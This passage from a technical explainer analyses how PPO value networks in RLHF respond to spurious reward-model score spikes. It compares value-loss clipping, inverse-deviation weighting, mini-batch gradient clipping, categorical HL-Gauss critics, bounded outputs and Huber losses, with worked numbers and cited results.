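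Li, Yan and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic only at positions 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, with a fourth near the end of very long responses. Average accuracy on seven math tests rose from 37.6% with PPO to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Three to eight positions worked well, but 16 or 64 improved little on PPO. Three random positions gave 36.6%, so the spacing of the positions mattered as well as their number.

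These runs used λ = 1. Li, Yan and colleagues point out that even then, the critic's errors don't necessarily cancel in a finite batch. These errors can also change an advantage's sign, which determines whether PPO applies the upper or lower clipping limit to the probability ratio on later passes.

Training the critic at fewer positions doesn't protect it from a spike, because the loss averages over the chosen positions. If responses have equal length, the spiked one keeps its 1/512 share of the loss average. When λ is below 1, a sharper critic also gives more of the credit to a phrase that the reward model overrates.

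### An experiment with planted spikes

To find the best λ under spikes, a researcher could add spikes deliberately to ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model, raising the score of about one response in 512 by 19 points. In half the runs, a fixed but arbitrary function of the text would pick the responses, so the errors would follow no pattern that the policy could learn. In the other half, a harmless phrase would trigger the bonus. The researcher would then use the original scores, without the bonus, to check whether the responses had improved by the reward model's own standard.

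The runs would compare policy λ fixed at 0.95, fixed at 1, and set by the length-adaptive rule with α = 0.05 and 0.4, using batches of 128, 512 and 4,096. All would start from the same warmed-up critic and keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets. They would omit whitening because it rescales a spike differently at each λ.

Each run would also need a second version whose critic trains on the original scores while the policy's advantages still include the bonus. At λ = 1 the two versions should perform about equally well, because the critic supplies only a baseline. If the gap between them widens as λ falls, spikes that the lower λ had kept from entering the advantages directly are reaching them through the critic. A low λ would be the better choice only if, over several repeats, it still gave higher original scores when the critic was trained with the bonus included.

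## How the value network learns from an outlier

When λ is below 1, a spurious score can reach most of a response's tokens through the critic, so it matters how far one score moves the critic's predictions. Trainers often limit the effect of outliers with value-loss clipping and gradient clipping, and recent papers propose changing the critic's loss.

### The pull of a single large error

For a prediction V and a return R, the squared-error gradient on the value head is the error times the last hidden state h:

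(V − R) h

At the same hidden state, an error of 19 therefore pulls 19 times as hard as an error of 1.

In the running example, the other 511 responses score exactly what the critic predicts, so the spike supplies the critic's entire gradient. In real batches, the other responses have errors too. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1.7, their squares add up to about 1,480, compared with 361 for the spike, so one response in 512 accounts for about a fifth of the total squared error.

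A single spike distorts the critic's estimates for responses with rare features far more than it distorts the critic's average estimate. The spike raises the average return of the whole batch by 0.04, about half the ordinary sampling error of that average. But if the spiked response contains a word that appears in only three others, the spike raises the average return of those four responses by 4.75, more than five times the ordinary sampling error.

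### Value-loss clipping

Value-loss clipping limits how far a prediction moves within one batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found it in OpenAI's standard PPO code, although the original PPO paper describes a plain squared error. The clipped loss is

max[ (V − R)², ( clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − R )² ]

V_old is the prediction at sampling time, and ε is how far the prediction may move from V_old. The table uses V_old = 1, a return of 20 and ε = 0.2.

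| Current prediction | Plain loss | Loss after clipping the prediction | Larger of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380.3 | 368.6 | 380.3 | full |
| 1 | 361.0 | 361.0 | 361.0 | full |
| 1.1 | 357.2 | 357.2 | 357.2 | full |
| 1.5 | 342.3 | 353.4 | 353.4 | zero |

Once the prediction V passes 1.2, the clipped loss is larger than the unclipped loss. The clipped loss no longer depends on V, so its gradient is zero and the spike stops raising the prediction. If other updates have pushed the prediction down to 0.5, away from the return, the unclipped loss is larger and its full gradient remains.

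The spike can nominally raise this prediction by 0.2 instead of 19. But the same limit applies when rewards really change. If the policy improves and typical scores rise by 10, the critic nominally needs 50 batches to catch up, and its predictions are too low until then.

The clip also affects ordinary responses, because it limits how far the value prediction can move regardless of the size of the error. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1.7, about nine in ten are larger than 0.2, so the clip can limit learning from almost any response. Engstrom and colleagues report that OpenAI's code first divided rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, which made 0.2 roughly a fifth of the typical spread in returns. The code also usually clipped rewards to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. An RLHF trainer that copies the 0.2 but uses raw reward-model scores has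 a much tighter limit relative to the spread in its returns.

For common words, the clip may never take effect. Suppose 100 responses contain a word, and in each batch the critic moves its prediction a fifth of the way to their average return. The spike then moves the prediction after that word by 0.2 × 19/100 = 0.038, well inside the permitted range. Clipping mainly limits changes to predictions on text found only in the spiked response, which the policy may never write again.

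### Steps that the clip does not limit

On the first gradient step after sampling, the current prediction equals the old one, so the clipped and unclipped losses are both 361 and have the same gradient. Clipping therefore has no effect on that step, and it never has any effect if the trainer makes only one critic update per batch.

On later steps, the clip removes the spike's gradient, but it doesn't limit how far a step can move the prediction. If the first update moves the prediction from 1 to 4, clipping stops the spike from pushing it further but doesn't bring it back to 1.2. Such a jump is more likely when the critic's learning rate is high, as in *T1*, where it is 15 times the policy's. Updates on other responses can also move the prediction, because the critic uses the same weights for all of them. PPO's policy clip has the same weakness. In simulated robot runs by Engstrom and colleagues,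 the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open library, lists a default clip range of 0.2 and four passes over each batch, with one update per pass, so clipping can affect three of the four updates. The library logs the share of value updates that the clip affects, which shows whether the setting matters in a given run. *S3AC* also uses the clipped loss and makes two passes over each batch when training the critic.

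### Evidence from robots and games

Most direct tests of value-loss clipping predate its use with language models. Engstrom and colleagues trained two simulated robots with every combination of four implementation details: value-loss clipping, reward scaling, network initialization and a falling learning rate. They name all of these except value-loss clipping as having a significant effect on reward.

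Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. They drew settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each choice, which approximates what a trainer would get after tuning the other settings. Value-loss clipping hurt performance at every range they tried. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, did worse than squared error on all five tasks, regardless of its threshold. Gradient clipping helped slightly, and its exact limit made little difference.

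*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports a more favorable result from a strategy game, where value-loss clipping improved performance on some maps when combined with policy clipping. The paper suggests that value-loss clipping helps only if the critic's estimates have high variance. But its printed formula takes the smaller of the two losses instead of the larger. In the example above, that version would let the prediction move all the way to 20, and it would remove the gradient that corrects a prediction that has moved the wrong way. If the experiments also used this formula, their results are weak evidence about the standard clip.

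None of these tasks contained false rewards. A very high return in a simulated robot task means that the robot did something good, so a loss that gives it less weight loses useful information. The studies show how much the safeguards harm learning when rewards are right, but they don't measure how much they help when a reward is badly wrong.

### Return noise and inverse-deviation weights

Even a critic that predicts the correct average makes an error on nearly every response, because returns vary by chance. *EasyPPO*, from September 2026, separates this noise from the critic's own mistakes. For a given state s, the expected squared size of the value head's gradient is

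‖h‖² [ (V − E[R | s])² + Var(R | s) ]

The first term in the brackets is the squared difference between the prediction and the true average return. The second is the variance of the returns. The cross term disappears because a return's deviation from its own average is zero on average.

Suppose the critic is off by 0.5 on two prompts whose returns have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. The bracketed sums are 0.26 and 4.25, so the noisier prompt's squared gradient is 16 times as large, although the critic is equally wrong about both. When the critic improves until it is off by only 0.1 on each, the sums become 0.02 and 4.01, a ratio of 200. Noise in the returns therefore accounts for a larger share of the gradient as the critic improves.

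*EasyPPO* therefore divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of the returns in that prompt's group of responses, then rescales the resulting weights to average one across prompts. A minimum standard deviation prevents groups with nearly identical returns from getting very large weights. On FrontierCS, a set of open-ended programming problems with continuous scores, each batch has 16 prompts, with a group of 32 responses per prompt.

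This weighting also guards against spurious scores, though it was designed for ordinary noise. Suppose the returns in each group have a standard deviation of 1, except that one response in one group scores 19 points too high. That group's standard deviation rises to 3.4, and its weight falls to 0.30. The spike now has the pull of an error of 5.8 instead of 19. A larger spike raises the standard deviation in proportion, so the pull never exceeds about 6.1, even for a score in the thousands. The drawback is that the other 31 responses to that prompt also lose 70% of their weight in that batch.

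A constant weight for each prompt would not change the critic's ideal prediction, since all responses to the prompt would count equally. But the trainer estimates the weights from the same responses it trains on, which *EasyPPO* acknowledges can introduce bias. Here the bias helps, because groups that contain a spike count for less. If one response in 512 gets 19 undeserved points, a critic trained without the weights eventually predicts about 0.037 too much. With the weights, the excess is about 0.011.

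The weights are less helpful when a phrase that the reward model overrates is spreading through the responses. If half the responses to a prompt contain the phrase, the group's standard deviation is about 9.5 and the prompt gets roughly a tenth of its usual weight. This slows the critic's learning about the prompt most when the prompt's rewards are changing fastest. Once every response contains the phrase, the standard deviation returns to 1, the prompt regains its usual weight, and the critic learns the inflated score at the normal rate.

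### Smaller batches for the critic

Gradient clipping scales down any critic gradient longer than a maximum length c. When a reward spike dominates the gradient of one large batch, clipping also reduces how much the critic learns from every other response. *EasyPPO* splits the batch into mini-batches and clips each one's gradient separately, so the clipping triggered by a spike affects only the responses in its own mini-batch.

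The paper proves a limit on the damage. Let B be the number of responses in a batch and m the number in a mini-batch. Replacing one response's gradient with anything at all changes only one mini-batch. Its clipped gradient has length at most c before and after the replacement, so it changes by at most 2c. Averaged over the B/m mini-batches, the change is at most

2c / (B/m) = 2cm/B

With c = 1 and B = 512, the limit is 2 for a single batch of 512 and 0.5 for mini-batches of 128. Two gradients of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so only the limit of 0.5 is a real restriction.

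To see the effect on the other responses, suppose the spike contributes a gradient of length 4 to the batch average, and everything else combined contributes a gradient of length 1 at right angles to it. In a mini-batch of 128 that contains the spike, the spike's contribution is four times as large, or 16. The table shows the average gradient after clipping, ignoring ordinary noise.

| Critic updates per batch | Ordinary responses | Spike |
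|---|---|---|
| One, with 512 responses | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Four, with 128 responses each | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The drawback is that the gradient of a mini-batch of 128 is noisier, with four times the variance of the full batch's gradient. The proof also treats the critic's weights as fixed while the trainer processes the mini-batches. In practice the critic changes after each one, and the Adam optimizer rescales each step, so *EasyPPO* does not claim a limit on how far the weights move. The limit it does prove is proportional to the threshold c. *S3AC* raised the critic's threshold from 1 to 10 to help the rest of the network learn, which makes the limit on an outlier's effect ten times higher.

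### Stability in EasyPPO's experiments

*EasyPPO* combines the weights and mini-batches with its rule of dropping truncated responses only from the policy's updates. The researchers trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on FrontierCS programming, competition math, and questions that require several web searches (Search-R1). Every method first trained its critic alone for 30 steps. The table gives each method's best validation score out of 100.

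| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, truncated responses dropped for policy only | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| PPO with HL-Gauss critic | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO beat the next-best method on all three tasks, but only by 0.9 to 1.5 points, and each figure comes from one run. Stability is the more important difference. EasyPPO kept its gains for the full 200 to 300 updates, while every other method collapsed on at least one task, which a table of best scores doesn't show.

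The researchers repeated the FrontierCS comparison with three different starting critics. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs of PPO with the same treatment of truncated responses did. This is encouraging but weak evidence that EasyPPO is more stable. If the methods were equally stable and two of the six runs collapsed, there would be a one-in-five chance that both were PPO runs.

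A further test removed the inverse-deviation weights. Performance dropped and then recovered when the critic was updated once per batch, but collapsed and stayed low when it was updated four times on smaller mini-batches. With the weights, both versions were stable. Smaller mini-batches therefore don't protect training by themselves, and may harm it when the returns are noisy. But both versions used the same learning rate, so the critic with four updates also changed more per batch, which may explain some of the collapse.

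In another series, the researchers lowered the learning rate as they increased the number of updates. More mini-batches brought the critic's explained variance above zero sooner, but runs with four or eight had the highest explained variance later in training. This fits the idea that limiting outliers matters most early and averaging out noise matters more once the critic is good.

Value-loss clipping can't explain the baselines' results. Their clip range was 0.2, but they updated the critic only once per batch, so the clip never took effect. The plain PPO runs also used λ = 1 and one policy update per batch, so critic errors should have added noise to the policy's updates without biasing them. Their collapses suggest that noise can be enough to ruin a run, although truncated responses may also have contributed.

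Rewards in these experiments were bounded to a range of at most two points. An outlier here might be a single success on a hard problem, and the critic should learn something from it. The calculations above suggest that the same measures would also limit the effect of a spurious reward of 20, but none of the experiments tested this.

### A critic that classifies returns

A different way to limit the pull of an outlier is to have the critic choose among ranges of returns. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the single output with 101 outputs, one for each of 101 equal bins. For rewards of 0 or 1, the bins cover −0.1 to 1.1. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities pᵢ, and the prediction is the average of the bin centers zᵢ weighted by those probabilities:

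V = Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ

The critic's target is also a distribution. HL-Gauss centers a narrow normal curve on the observed return and gives each bin the share qᵢ of the curve's area that falls inside it. The curve's standard deviation is three quarters of a bin's width, so most of the target lies in two or three neighboring bins. The critic learns by minimizing the cross-entropy between its prediction and this target, and PPO still uses only the single number V.

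The gradient with respect to output i is

pᵢ − qᵢ

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient on each output is at most 1 in size. Under squared error, the corresponding gradient would be 19 for a return of 20 and 1,999 for a return of 2,000.

Suppose the bins extend far enough to include 20, and the critic assigns a probability of 99.9% to the bin at 1 and 0.1% to the bin at 20. After a return of 20, a small gradient step on the outputs raises the prediction by 0.04 times the step size. With a single output and squared error, the prediction would rise by about 19 times the step size. The two losses need different step sizes, so the difference in practice is smaller than this, but the prediction of a critic with bins still moves little at first after a return to which it assigned a very low probability.

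A categorical critic reacts slowly to a rare spike, but with more training it learns the same average as a critic trained with squared error. This is because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each return occurs. If one response in 512 scores 20 and the rest score 1, the best prediction under either loss is 1.037. A Huber critic, by contrast, permanently gives the spike less influence.

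A return far outside the bins has to be clipped before the critic can learn from it. Suppose a trainer uses bins from −6 to 9 for a reward model whose scores usually lie between −5 and 8. For a return of 20, the normal curve has virtually no area inside the bins. Rescaling would put nearly all of the target in the top bin in exact arithmetic, but in a computer every bin's share rounds to zero and the rescaling fails. The code therefore has to clip the return to 9 first, and the critic learns from an 8-point error instead of a 19-point one. If the policy later improves until ordinary responses score 12, the critic still can't predict more than 9. Extending the bins to 25 fixes this, but the critic then learns from the spike at its full size.

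*Start Classifying* also found that returns at the edge of the bins' range make poor targets because half of the normal curve falls outside it, so its bins extend 0.1 beyond the possible rewards. Spikes clipped to the bins' range would all land on its edge.

### Conflicting results for HL-Gauss

In *Start Classifying*, the method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five math benchmarks from 15.9% with an ordinary critic to 18.7%. On search questions, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.1%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also improved. The smooth target seems to matter more than the number of outputs. A critic that put the whole target in one bin scored 14.9%, and one with two outcomes, success and failure, scored 15.5%.

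The paper also compared the critics' predictions with success rates from 256 completions of each unfinished solution. HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, by 19%. The ordinary critic was least accurate on solutions that were likely to fail, whose chances of success it overestimated. The average advantage of a wrong answer was 2.6 times the size of that of a right one with the ordinary critic, and about the same size with HL-Gauss. This ratio is weaker evidence, because an accurate critic would give equal sizes only if half the answers were right.

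*EasyPPO* tested the same kind of critic, with the same bins for rewards between 0 and 1, and the benefit mostly disappeared. HL-Gauss beat plain PPO by 2.9 points on search, but trailed it by 0.9 on AIME 2024 and by 2.5 on FrontierCS, where its policy collapsed. The papers used different models and each comparison used one run, so neither paper refutes the other. The FrontierCS result is more worrying for ordinary RLHF, because FrontierCS gives continuous scores, which resemble a reward model's scores more than right-or-wrong rewards do.

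### Limits on the critic's output

Qi and colleagues keep the squared error and restrict what the critic can predict. An ordinary value head produces a number z, and the prediction is

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) ( ½ + arctan(z)/π )

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards. Besides their small-scale test, they trained on about 40,000 math problems with a critic that could see the answer. Removing the limit there slowed the growth of the training reward and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025.

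With a learned reward model, the limit would cap how far spikes could push the critic's predictions, but not the gradient from each spike. If the range is −5 to 8, the slope of this curve is about 4 at a prediction of 1, so a return of 20 produces a gradient on z, the curve's input, about four times as large as it would on an ordinary unbounded output. The prediction can never pass 8, but it can get stuck near it. At 7.9 the curve is about 1,700 times flatter than at 1, so later, correct scores would bring the prediction down very slowly. Clipping the return to the same range before training would help, since it reduces the error at a prediction of 1 from 19 to 7.

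### A critic that ignores outliers

At λ = 1, the critic's prediction is only a baseline, so the policy's updates stay unbiased even if the critic doesn't fit outliers at all. A Huber loss, value-loss clipping or a limited output range can therefore change how noisy the updates are, but not their average direction.

For the same reason, a robust critic can't correct the direction of an update when the reward model got it wrong. If the spiked response scores 20 and the robust critic predicts 1, every token gets an advantage of 19. A critic that had fully learned from one such spike in 512 responses would predict 1.037 and give an advantage of 18.96. The robust critic helps with other responses. If a spike would raise an ordinary critic's predictions on later text by 0.5, a Huber loss that is linear beyond an error of 1 would reduce the spike's gradient by a factor of 19, and the rise to about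 0.03.

This protection ends once a flaw is common. The table shows predictions just before the policy writes either an overrated phrase, which scores 20, or something sound, which scores 1. The Huber loss again becomes linear at an error of 1.

| Share with the phrase | Squared error: prediction | Squared error: advantage of sound text | Huber: prediction | Huber: advantage of sound text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
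| 10% | 2.9 | −1.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 40% | 8.6 | −7.6 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| 60% | 12.4 | −11.4 | 19.3 | −18.3 |
| 90% | 18.1 | −17.1 | 19.9 | −18.9 |

The Huber critic treats responses containing the phrase as outliers until they make up about half of all responses, and then treats responses without it as outliers. Training therefore switches abruptly from rewarding the phrase to penalizing responses that lack it. As before, the choice of critic doesn't change how strongly training favors the phrase on average.

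A robust critic can reduce the effect of a spike more when λ is below 1. With the same Huber loss, the spike affects the critic only as much as an error of 1 would, so at λ = 0.95 the postponed credit that an ordinary early word receives through the critic falls from 19 to 1. The quantile loss in DVPO similarly limits the influence of outliers. The last tokens of the response still receive nearly the full 19, and only limiting the reward or the advantage would reduce that.

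The Huber critic also discounts rare scores that are deserved. Suppose one approach to a task always scores 1, and a riskier one scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky approach averages 2, but the Huber critic predicts only 0.25 for it, because each score of 10 moves the prediction no more than an error of 1 would. At a low λ, the policy learns early choices from these predictions, so it would favor the safe approach. A similar effect may partly explain why the Huber loss performed poorly in the robot study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who recommend a λ of 0.9.
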